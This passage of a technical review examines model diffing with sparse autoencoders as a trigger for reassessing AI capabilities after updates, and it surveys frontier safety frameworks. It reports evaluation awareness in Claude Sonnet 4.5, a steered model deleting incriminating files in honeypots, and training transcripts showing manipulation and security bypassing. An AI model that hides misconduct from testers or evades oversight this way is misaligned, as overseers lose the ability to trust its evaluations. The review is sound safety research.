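The assessor needs to know who could use the ability and when. If the update only brought out an existing ability, the assessment of the reference checkpoint probably understated what that model could do. The old version is then a concern too, especially if its weights are public, because anyone able to fine-tune or steer it might bring out the same ability. If the ability is new, the old assessment can stand for the old version. The new version needs testing in either case, because it now does by default what the old one did not. Most users can only type prompts, so they gain the ability with the update.

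### Features with the names of capabilities

Some studies describe feature changes as capability changes because of how the latents are labelled. The clearest case is *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025), which examined a chat version of Gemma 2 9B before and after SimPO, a method that trains a model to favour the kinds of answer people like.

The researchers first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two chat models, the comparison a developer would run after an update. It found no exclusive latents, and most relative norm differences were between 0.3 and 0.6. They then compared each chat model with the original base model and found 113 latents specific to the ordinary chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus labelled these latents, and the researchers compared the share in each category.

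The paper reports that instruction following rose by 151.7% and safety by 32.8%. These are changes in the share of labels, and the shares match whole numbers of latents out of 112 and 89:

| Category | Share before | Share after | Reported change | Latents implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.79% | 4.49% | +151.7% | 2 → 4 |
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 → 8 |
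| Safety and moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 → 19 |
| Specialised capabilities, including code | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 → 21 |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% | 4 → 1 |

The 32.8% rise in safety corresponds to one extra latent, and most of that rise comes from the smaller total. The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, so differences of one or two latents could easily be due to chance.

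The only check against performance was a comparison with LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and the results matched only in part. Instruction following had the largest rise in latents, but its LMArena score rose by only 12 points, compared with 20 overall. The share of latents for code generation fell, yet the coding score rose by 19 points, or by 6 after a correction for writing style. The maths score rose by 10 points, but fell by 12 when the same correction was applied. Votes also depend on what people like, so the scores reflect propensity as well as capability. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish what caused the differences in performance. The direct comparison that found nothing is probably more informative for a developer.

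Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, school maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. An SAE trained on the original model then encoded the activations of each copy. The activations themselves kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the original, but the lists of latent activations diverged much further. In layer 22 of 26, their similarity fell to 0.71 after the maths training and, according to the paper's table, 0.56 after the inference training. (The introduction gives 0.51.)

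Scale explains part of this contrast. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are still about 16 degrees apart, so the new vector has a component perpendicular to the old one that is 28% of the new vector's length. The SAE also sets a latent to zero whenever its signal is below a threshold, so if the threshold is 1, a fall from 1.05 to 0.95 switches the latent off.

Training on maths and training on refusals changed the features by practically the same amount overall, leaving latent similarities of 0.708 and 0.707 in layer 22, even though one was meant to improve a skill and the other to change a disposition. The features that changed did not reliably match the task either. After the inference training, code features made up 40% of those that switched on or off in layer 22, although that is only four features out of ten. Chopra reports no accuracy on any of the four tasks, so the study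 cannot show whether larger feature changes came with larger gains.

### Features tied to task accuracy

Removing a feature and measuring the effect on a task gives much better evidence. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* for models that had learned to process images. They adapted stage-wise diffing. They took SAEs trained on three language models and trained them further on activations from the versions that could read images. They kept the latents that responded to images and whose decoder vectors had rotated most, then looked for those that were more active on questions about spatial relations. To exclude latents that merely responded to words such as "left", they replaced the questions with neutral prompts and kept only the latents that stayed active.

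Removing the leading spatial features one at a time lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 6 to 31 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing random features lowered spatial accuracy by 0.5 points. The figures for the leading features are somewhat inflated because the researchers tested each feature on the examples that activated it most and reported the features with the largest effects.

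Looking for features that had changed between versions helped the researchers find ones that a particular skill depended on. In PaliGemma 2, removing features chosen only for being more active on spatial questions lowered spatial accuracy by about 15 points on average, but it also lowered general accuracy by 26 points. When features were chosen with the full set of filters, removing them lowered spatial accuracy by 12.3 points and general accuracy by only 0.1. In another of the models, removing the top ten spatial latents from an SAE trained from scratch on the image-reading version had almost no effect.

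Batra and colleagues also removed the same ten features from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which could already process images but had not yet been instruction-tuned. The average drop was 3.2 points in the earlier version and 12.3 in the later one, though for "ahead of" the drop was identical in both. Instruction tuning had made the model rely on these features more, but that doesn't mean it made the model better at spatial questions, since a model can come to depend on a feature for something it previously did in another way.

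Steering the earlier version, using directions from the later one together with the discovered features, raised its spatial accuracy by an average of 12.6 points across the ten relations. The earlier version may therefore already have had some of the ability. Alternatively, steering may only have improved how it handled yes-or-no questions, the test's format.

### Following features through pretraining

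Models clearly gain capabilities during pretraining, so it should be the easiest setting in which to connect new features to new skills. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a series of pretraining snapshots. Most features began to form around a particular point in training, and more complex features emerged later. An attribution analysis linked the features' development to task performance.

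Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject-verb agreement in detail, such as continuing "The octopi" with "have" rather than "has". In Pythia-1B, a small open model, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. The researchers trained crosscoders on snapshots from before and after such jumps.

They also replaced the relative decoder norm with a measure based on the task. The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is how much removing it shifts the model's preference from the correct word towards the wrong one. The researchers estimated it for each snapshot and calculated

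$$\text{RelIE}_i=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^{\text{new}}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{\text{old}}|+|\text{IE}_i^{\text{new}}|}$$

If removing a latent has an effect of 0.1 in the old snapshot and 0.9 in the new one, the score is 0.9, even if the two decoder vectors are equally long, which makes the relative decoder norm 0.5. The score measures the latent's importance, whether it helps or harms performance.

To test both measures, they removed the ten most important latents one at a time and checked which snapshot this harmed more. The relative decoder norm often predicted this well, but not always. Its rank correlation with the result was 0.94 in one Pythia comparison but only 0.32 in another, where the new measure's was 0.93. The new measure has an advantage in this test because it estimates the effect of removal. Like OpenAI's attribution method, it needs known examples, so it cannot reveal a skill nobody has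 thought to test.

The features kept changing after the skill had stopped improving. Pythia's accuracy stayed roughly level between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but latents appeared that mattered to agreement only in the later snapshot, including one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs. Early latents tended to respond to particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later ones to broader grammatical classes. In OLMo-1B, another small model, accuracy was also mostly flat after 33 billion tokens, while activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

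An alarm based on new task-relevant features would therefore have kept firing long after the models stopped improving at the one skill that Bayazit and colleagues measured. Some of the new features may have served other skills, at which the models were presumably still improving.

### What the other version may still know

The Pythia result also shows why a latent exclusive to one version is poor evidence about what the other version can do. The snapshot at 4 billion tokens chose the right verb about as often as the later one without relying on the later grammatical latents, so it had another way to do the task.

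The same caution applies to the exclusive latents for everyday subjects, such as leap years, that Jiralerspong and Bricken found when comparing Llama with Qwen. Suppose a diff finds a chemistry latent only in the updated model. The old version may represent the same chemistry across several latents, at another layer, or on text that the researchers didn't use. It may also be worse at chemistry. To tell whether the update brought a gain, researchers would have to compare the two versions' answers to chemistry questions. It would also be a mistake to infer equal capability from a shared feature. Both Llama models had the backtracking direction, but only one of them could use it to backtrack.

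### Gains without a new feature

Most methods for comparing features are badly suited to detecting that a model has become better at ordering its steps, because they run the same text through both versions, which fixes the order. Even when researchers let each version write its own solution, averaging over tokens removes the order. Suppose one version plans, calculates and then checks, while the other checks before it calculates. If each kind of step takes up a third of the text, the latent for each kind has the same average activation in both versions, even though only the first order is useful.

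Another approach is to analyse how activations change from step to step. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) treats a model's written reasoning as a process that switches between a few hidden states, each with its own typical pattern of change. In models from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the reasoning versions had more distinct transitions between states than their base models did. Transplanting the reasoning versions' dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. Like the hybrid experiment, this indicates that at least part of the gain comes from how a model moves between steps. A developer could compare these transitions before and after an update, but would still need task scores to tell whether a change in them was an improvement.

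Other updates do not touch the weights at all. A developer may give a model notes from earlier conversations, a search tool or a calculator, or let it write for longer before it answers. In a standard language model, the activation at token *t* depends only on the weights *W* and the tokens up to that point:

$$x_t=F_W(s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

If the weights and the text are the same, the activations are the same too, apart from rounding errors. Every activation-based method will show no change, and so will a comparison of weights or next-token probabilities. That result is correct for the model, but the system people use may now be able to do much more.

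To see any effect of a memory, researchers have to include its contents *m* in one side of the comparison:

$$\Delta_t=F_W(m,s_1,\dots,s_t)-F_W(s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

Comparing a model's activations with and without notes before a question involves only one model, so a single SAE can encode both sides and no crosscoder is necessary. But almost any text placed before a question will change the activations that follow, so a fair control would insert irrelevant notes of the same length. Even then, the difference may reflect little more than the subject of the notes. Notes that contain a working procedure could activate many of the same features as notes that only mention it, though only the first would help someone carry it out.

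Abilities that depend on tools are even harder to assess this way, because some of the work happens outside the model. Suppose a model cannot multiply two twelve-digit numbers reliably, and the developer connects it to a calculator. If the comparison includes the calculator's instructions and results, the activations may show the model calling the calculator and using the answer, but they won't show the multiplication, which the calculator does. To find out whether the system has gained an ability, assessors have to test it on the task with the calculator connected.

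## Feature comparison in laboratory reviews and reassessment rules

Developers have started to compare internal features when they review their own models before release. The best-documented case is Claude Sonnet 4.5. In autumn 2025, Anthropic described the comparison in the model's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release. The company believed it was the first to audit the internals of a frontier language model before release.

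### What Anthropic compared

Anthropic compared two snapshots from a single training run: one from early in post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and the finished model. It used one SAE for both, as Wang and colleagues did in their GPT-4o study. Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. It then ranked the latents by how much their average activation per token had risen.

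The team used eight sets of text. Four contained scenarios meant to tempt the model to misbehave. One of these used artificial "honeypot" scenarios, such as a chance to delete incriminating files unobserved, and the other three covered blackmail, research sabotage and financial crime. Two more sets covered sycophancy and the model's opinions. The last two, random pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions, served largely as controls. A language model labelled most latents, and researchers relabelled the interesting ones by hand.

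Several latents for fake or fictional material were among the ten that rose most on the misbehaviour tests. The table gives the ranks of four latents that Anthropic singled out, with a dash for any rank below tenth.

| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
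| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |

On the honeypots, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise there. On the other three sets, the measurements also included the model's answers, so the cause is less clear.

The rest of the top ten looked much less relevant, including latents for colons after field names in data files, fragments of words, and C# code. The latent that rose most on the financial-crime scenarios concerned sexual role-play. Someone had to read the labels and recognise a theme, as in the earlier work on misaligned models.

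In the controls, activations barely changed on pretraining documents, which is encouraging. They changed a lot on ordinary chat questions, but mostly in latents for the format of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human". An alarm based only on the size of the change would have gone off because of this formatting.

Two latents that became less active on the honeypots respond to harmful, "mystical" AI characters and to jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic reads their decline as a sign of real improvement. It found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, though it calls these experiments "far from airtight".

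Anthropic also used Goodfire's method of amplifying differences in output scores to compare the finished model with the early snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model in the series. Amplification made the model identify honeypots as tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. This supports the SAE finding without using an SAE. Of the two comparisons, only this one included an earlier released model, as a check against a reference checkpoint would have to.

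### Steering against test awareness

The rise mattered because Claude models rarely take harmful actions after saying they are being tested. A model that recognises tests without saying so could therefore look better behaved in testing than it would be in use. Anthropic calls recognising a test "evaluation awareness".

To see whether it affected behaviour, the researchers steered the finished model against 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the latents in the table, and six were other latents found less systematically. The remaining four were contrastive directions, each the difference between activations on two opposed prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the text that followed as a fictional scenario and the other described it as a real one.

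| Test | Answers that mentioned testing, before steering | Misaligned actions, before steering | Misaligned actions, after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on direction |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent at most |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

There were 100 honeypot prompts, so each percentage point is one prompt. Most directions produced misaligned actions on zero to five prompts. Ten random latents, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions and reduced talk of testing by less. This is good evidence that the effect did not come simply from disturbing the model. The random latents are a weaker control for the four contrastive directions, because Anthropic did not scale those directions to the same length as the latents.

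Other explanations are still possible. A direction might represent both test awareness and something closer to ethics, although Anthropic thinks this is less likely because neither the contrastive prompts nor the latents' top examples concern good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have impaired the model's reasoning. In one example, the steered model worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the incriminating files without discussing the deletion. The researchers tuned the steering strength by hand and say they need a more systematic method.

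Even at its highest, the steered model's rate of misaligned actions did not exceed Claude Sonnet 4's, which was about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% in the sabotage scenarios. When the researchers steered the early snapshot instead, misaligned actions rose further and sometimes exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's rate on the honeypots. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on recognising tests.

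The latents were much less useful for predicting individual answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of the 100 honeypots from the early snapshot, because the finished model gave too few answers that did not mention testing. Among the answers that did not mention it, the activations of the four latents separated aligned from misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Activations from the prompt alone did even worse. Evidently, a latent can become more active over training and influence behaviour under steering, yet explain very little about why one answer is misaligned and another is not.

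### Test awareness and dangerous capabilities

These results concern disposition and test awareness, not a dangerous capability. Recognising a test is a kind of ability, but Anthropic suspects the model already had it near the start of post-training. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the model directly whether it was in a test, it was not especially good at telling compared with earlier models. Training seems to have made this ability more prominent in the model's processing, so a reviewer who took the rising latents as a sign of a new skill would have raised a false alarm.

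The comparison was still useful because it cast doubt on another measurement. If a new version treats more scenarios as tests, some of its improvement on those scenarios may not carry over to real use, and its scores are no longer directly comparable with the old version's. A feature comparison can therefore give a developer a reason to redesign a test even when it doesn't show what the model can do.

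Anthropic used the model's performance on tasks to decide separately whether it had dangerous capabilities. It ran automated tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and autonomy. The results ruled out the capabilities that would have required ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of safeguards, and Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections.

### Later uses of internal features

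Anthropic recommended making audits of model internals a standard part of pre-release testing. Its later work mostly uses features to examine one model's behaviour rather than to compare two versions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers find transcripts with worrying behaviour, identify latents active in them, and may then use those latents as probes on other transcripts. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, researchers used contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents.

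The researchers also call the work "unwieldy", because an SAE produces a separate list of latents for every token. A reply of 500 tokens with 100 active latents on each gives 50,000 activations to interpret. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE, which would leave only 100 to interpret. In one example from their test on a small Qwen model, an assistant gave a wrong answer to a number puzzle. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to such puzzles.

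A Claude model that judged the two kinds of description preferred the averaged latents for completeness 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones. Averaging would make a list of changes after an update easier to read, but it could lose the specific details that an assessor would want to test.

With Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic moved from examining test scenarios to examining training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card, an automated pipeline searched reinforcement learning transcripts and flagged those in which a latent's activation reached the 99th percentile. It found episodes of strategic manipulation, bypassing security and knowingly breaking rules. In one, the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them,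 and a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active on words such as "dishonest". If the pipeline calculates the percentile separately for each batch of transcripts, it will flag some even in a harmless batch.

Two other findings in the summary complicate setting a threshold on activation. Latents for transgression made a forbidden action more likely at moderate strength but led the model to refuse at high strength. A latent's effect could also change during post-training. A higher activation therefore does not always mean more risk, and the same activation in two versions of the model may have different consequences. The analyses used various early versions, so their findings may not apply to the one that Anthropic released.

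These episodes are also evidence about what a model tends to do. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as one limitation that such capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

OpenAI has put more weight on the reasoning its models write before they answer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) announces wider monitoring of this text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute. If a developer will use that much compute for continuous monitoring, the compute needed for an occasional feature comparison is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

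OpenAI also relied on tests for its most important recent decision about a capability. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, explains that the company gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations before concluding that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's agent for comparing model versions, described earlier, likewise uses the models' answers rather than their activations.

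### What obliges a developer to reassess an updated model

Developers wrote most of the reassessment rules themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a published framework for severe risks. The early frameworks used compute and elapsed time to decide when to retest a model. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic also once used a three-month interval. Its policy history (Anthropic, 2026) records that it extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work, after finishing one round of tests three days late.

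A developer can easily check compute and dates, but they are poor indicators of what an update does. OpenAI notes that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". Current rules therefore depend more on changes in capability.

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which it still listed as current on 2 December. OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Constantin reported that the company was rewriting it in August 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union.

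The European rules come from the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin have described when the Code's assessments are due.

| Framework | What prompts an assessment or a new analysis |
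|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Time: a risk report every three to six months. Capability: an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Capability: every new frontier model, and "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
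| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Time: a check every six months on whether its model report needs updating. Material change: for example, if "the model's capabilities materially change through further post-training" |
| EU Code, as described by CSET and Gilbert + Tobin | A full assessment before release and before a "significant update", with lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points" |

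Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. It does not issue its regular risk reports with every release, so an ordinary update may not be covered until the next report.

Google DeepMind's reassessment triggers have moved from compute towards measured performance. Version 2.0 of its framework, from early 2025, provides for regular tests and for evaluating any model that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities". Its "early warning evaluations" have an "alert threshold" that signals when a model may be approaching a critical capability level. The newest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the focus on capability levels and adds lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. Google DeepMind (2025)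 describes these lower levels as a way to notice less extreme risks sooner.

### Whether internal features count

None of these triggers mentions internal features. The two OpenAI documents and the main sections of Anthropic's policy contain no rule that requires a new capability assessment when a model's representations change.

Some of the frameworks mention interpretability, but for other purposes. Anthropic plans to use it to help assess its models' alignment, meaning their behavioural patterns and propensities, once its models can automate research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists steering among possible safeguards against misuse, and interpretability among possible ways to control deception. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention interpretability.

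A feature comparison would be admissible as evidence. Anthropic's risk reports can include "other evidence" besides evaluation results, and OpenAI bases its threshold decisions on the "totality of available evidence". The EU chapter defines model evaluations broadly, as "a range of methods used in assessing systemic risks". A template framework by METR (2025), which marks passages derived from the Code, includes open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". Comparing the features of two model versions could contribute to such testing.

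Feature comparison would fit most clearly into OpenAI's rule for incremental updates. The *Preparedness Framework* covers an update if its capabilities have risen unexpectedly, but the developer needs some sign of the rise before it runs the full tests. Under a footnote, versions fine-tuned from a model below the "High" threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". The footnote does not specify what would count as a reason. Scores on a few quick tests would be an obvious one, and a new latent for laboratory protocols could be another.

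OpenAI would not have to do much about such a latent under the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile has changed. At its six-monthly check, it can leave its report unchanged if capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

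The latent also could not replace a capability test, because a feature comparison does not require the model to attempt a task. The *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The frameworks also leave their key terms to the developer's judgement, with no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable" or "materially change". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, similarly complains that Google's framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

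Ordinary tests do not always show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold either. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that the decision would not depend on those assessments alone.

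## Building a reassessment trigger and estimating its errors

None of the main safety frameworks requires a new assessment when a model's internal features change. The procedure below is therefore a proposal based on evidence about individual methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix a reference checkpoint, the last version to receive a full capability assessment. Train an SAE on it and leave that dictionary unchanged until the next full assessment.
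2. Fix a set of text. It should contain general text, ordinary chats and plenty of material from each field where a new ability would be dangerous, such as laboratory biology or finding software flaws. Worked solutions to hard problems belong in it too, because some features may be active only while a model is solving something.
3. After each update, run the text through the new version and compare the results with stored results from the reference checkpoint. Score how far each latent rose or fell in each field, and how much the reconstruction error changed. Compare the output probabilities as well, since this takes little extra work and has a good record.
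4. Raise an alarm if the largest score passes a threshold set in advance with null comparisons.
5. After an alarm, label the latents responsible, and have a person read the passages behind the labels. If the reconstruction error caused the alarm, train a difference SAE or a BatchTopK crosscoder to find out what the old dictionary could not describe.
6. Steer both versions with the flagged directions, use random directions as a control, and score the results on tasks.
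7. Order a targeted assessment if the flagged latents point to one field. Order a full one if they point to several, if nobody can label a large change, or if the targeted assessment finds a gain.

Steering should help decide what to test first, but a failure to steer is inconclusive, so it should not cancel an alarm in a dangerous field. Asking both versions of the model the relevant questions is a more direct test.

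### Why the reference checkpoint stays fixed

Comparing each version only with its predecessor would let small changes add up unnoticed. Suppose each update makes a latent 8% more active, and the alarm goes off at 25%. Each comparison shows a rise of 8%, so the alarm never goes off. After ten updates, which would take about two years at GPT-4o's pace, the latent is 1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.2 times as active as when assessors last tested the model. Comparing each version with the reference checkpoint would set off the alarm after the third update, when the total rise reaches 26%.

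Directions can drift in the same way. If each update rotates a feature by 10 degrees in the same plane, its cosine similarity with the previous version is always 0.98, but after nine updates it is perpendicular to its original direction.

Harmless changes also add up. If they are independent, their combined size typically grows with the square root of the number of updates, so after nine updates it is about three times that of one. A threshold set on single harmless updates would then be too low, so some null comparisons should span several harmless updates in a row. Bricken and colleagues also warn that a model's whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important difference. With a fixed dictionary, this rotation would appear as a change in almost every latent and a higher reconstruction error even on ordinary text.

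A comparison with the previous version is still useful for identifying which update caused a change. But the reference checkpoint should move only after a full assessment, because a targeted assessment of chemistry doesn't measure changes that have built up in other fields since the last full one.

### Setting the threshold

A dictionary gives an alarm many chances to go off by accident. Suppose it has 1,000 latents that vary independently, and a harmless update has a 0.1% chance of pushing each one over its threshold. The chance of at least one false flag is

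$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

To hold that chance to 5%, the rate *p* for each latent has to satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.005\%$$

Real dictionaries are much larger. Minder and colleagues used one with 73,728 latents on Gemma, and at that size each latent's rate would have to be about 0.00007%.

Overlapping latents tend to move together, so the true chance of a false alarm is probably lower than this calculation gives, but by an unknown amount. Measuring a rate of 0.005% for each latent directly would also take tens of thousands of null comparisons. Calibrating the largest score is much easier. The developer runs 19 null comparisons, records the highest score that any latent reached in each, and uses the highest of the 19 as the threshold. If the next harmless update is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has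 a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This calculation does not assume that latents are independent.

That figure is an average over many possible sets of 19 null comparisons. In any one set, the highest score might be low, and there is a 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38% chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5%. With 59 comparisons, that chance falls below 5%.

Some latents change after almost any update. Bricken and colleagues noticed one that stood out in several of their comparisons, including the control, although it had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Scaling each latent's change by its usual variation would keep such latents from setting the threshold for all the others:

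$$z_i=\frac{|\Delta_i-m_i|}{s_i}$$

Here *Δᵢ* is the change in the latent's average activation, and *mᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the mean and standard deviation of that change across a separate group of null comparisons. A formatting latent that usually changes by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.02, scores 1 if it now changes by 0.06. A toxicology latent that usually changes by 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.001, scores 8 if it now changes by 0.009, even though its change is much smaller. Very rare latents would need a minimum value for *sᵢ*, because otherwise a single unusual passage could produce a very large score.

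The null comparisons have to resemble real updates. Comparing a model with an identical copy is too easy a test. The control for stage-wise diffing flagged latents merely because the text was unusual. A useful set would include fine-tunes on new samples of ordinary data, on a new answer format, and on harmless material from the dangerous fields, such as school chemistry. Developers would need to use capability tests to confirm that these fine-tunes left the abilities of concern unchanged.

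To estimate how often the trigger misses real changes, the developer needs positive controls, which are fine-tunes that measurably improve a skill. If the trigger caught all of 14 such fine-tunes, the developer could be about 95% confident that it catches more than 80% of similar changes, because a trigger that caught only 80% would have about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of catching all 14. No such estimate exists yet for capabilities.

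### How many alarms would be real

Even a fairly accurate trigger would produce mostly false alarms if few updates matter. Suppose that 5% of updates matter, and that the trigger catches 80% of those and goes off after 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 updates, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update matters | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Update is harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
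| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are real. The trigger could still be useful if an alarm usually leads to a targeted test, since assessors would investigate 13.5% of updates and find 80% of the ones that matter. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would raise the share of real alarms to 46%. If only 1% of updates matter, though, only about 7% of the original trigger's alarms are real, and assessors might soon stop taking alarms seriously. A developer that releases many tiny updates therefore needs a stricter threshold than one that releases a few large ones.

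### Text, layers and missing features

The trigger can't detect a change if the sampled text never activates the feature behind it. A latent that is active on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of ten million tokens. In 100,000 tokens about its subject, where it might be active on one token in a thousand, it would activate about 100 times. Adding specialist text therefore improves detection of such changes far more than adding general text.

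Kempf and colleagues found the same problem when comparing outputs. They compared a model trained on risky financial advice with the original on ordinary user prompts, and the difference in harmful advice appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts. They suggest choosing prompts to suit the behaviours of interest. But the more a developer tailors the prompts, the more the trigger depends on guessing where a new ability might appear, and the less it adds to what a longer list of tests would provide.

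Most comparisons examine a single layer near the middle of the model, where a change in another layer may leave little trace. Testing can show which layer works best for a known concept, but not for an unforeseen capability. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used four of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Covering more layers also makes false flags more likely. In the earlier example, using four layers with 1,000 latents each would raise the false-alarm rate from 63% to 98%, so the threshold has to be based on the largest score across all four layers.

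The dictionary may also have no latent for the feature that changed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested this on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look respectable. Yet three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The best design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every token, recovered 43%.

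Real features may be easier to recover than randomly chosen directions, but a specialised skill is likely to be among the rare features. The procedure therefore scores reconstruction error separately for each field. A rise in error confined to text about software flaws would justify investigating even if no latent had changed, although it would not show what was new.

### Different seeds, different latents

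How much the random seed changes a dictionary depends on the model and the dictionary's design. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which reported the 30% overlap for Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose also trained dictionaries for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Two of these shared 42% of their latents, counting latents as the same if both their encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, so a design that avoids false "new" latents in a crosscoder is not necessarily the most reproducible.

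Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the small model GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most latents reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. However, the researchers measured importance over general text, where a rare and dangerous skill would also look unimportant.

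Unstable latents from different runs have also been found to span much the same subspace. For example, two dictionaries might describe the same plane, one with latents along its horizontal and vertical axes and the other with latents along the diagonals. No latent in one would match a latent in the other. A developer could therefore measure the change within a group of related latents instead of relying on any single one.

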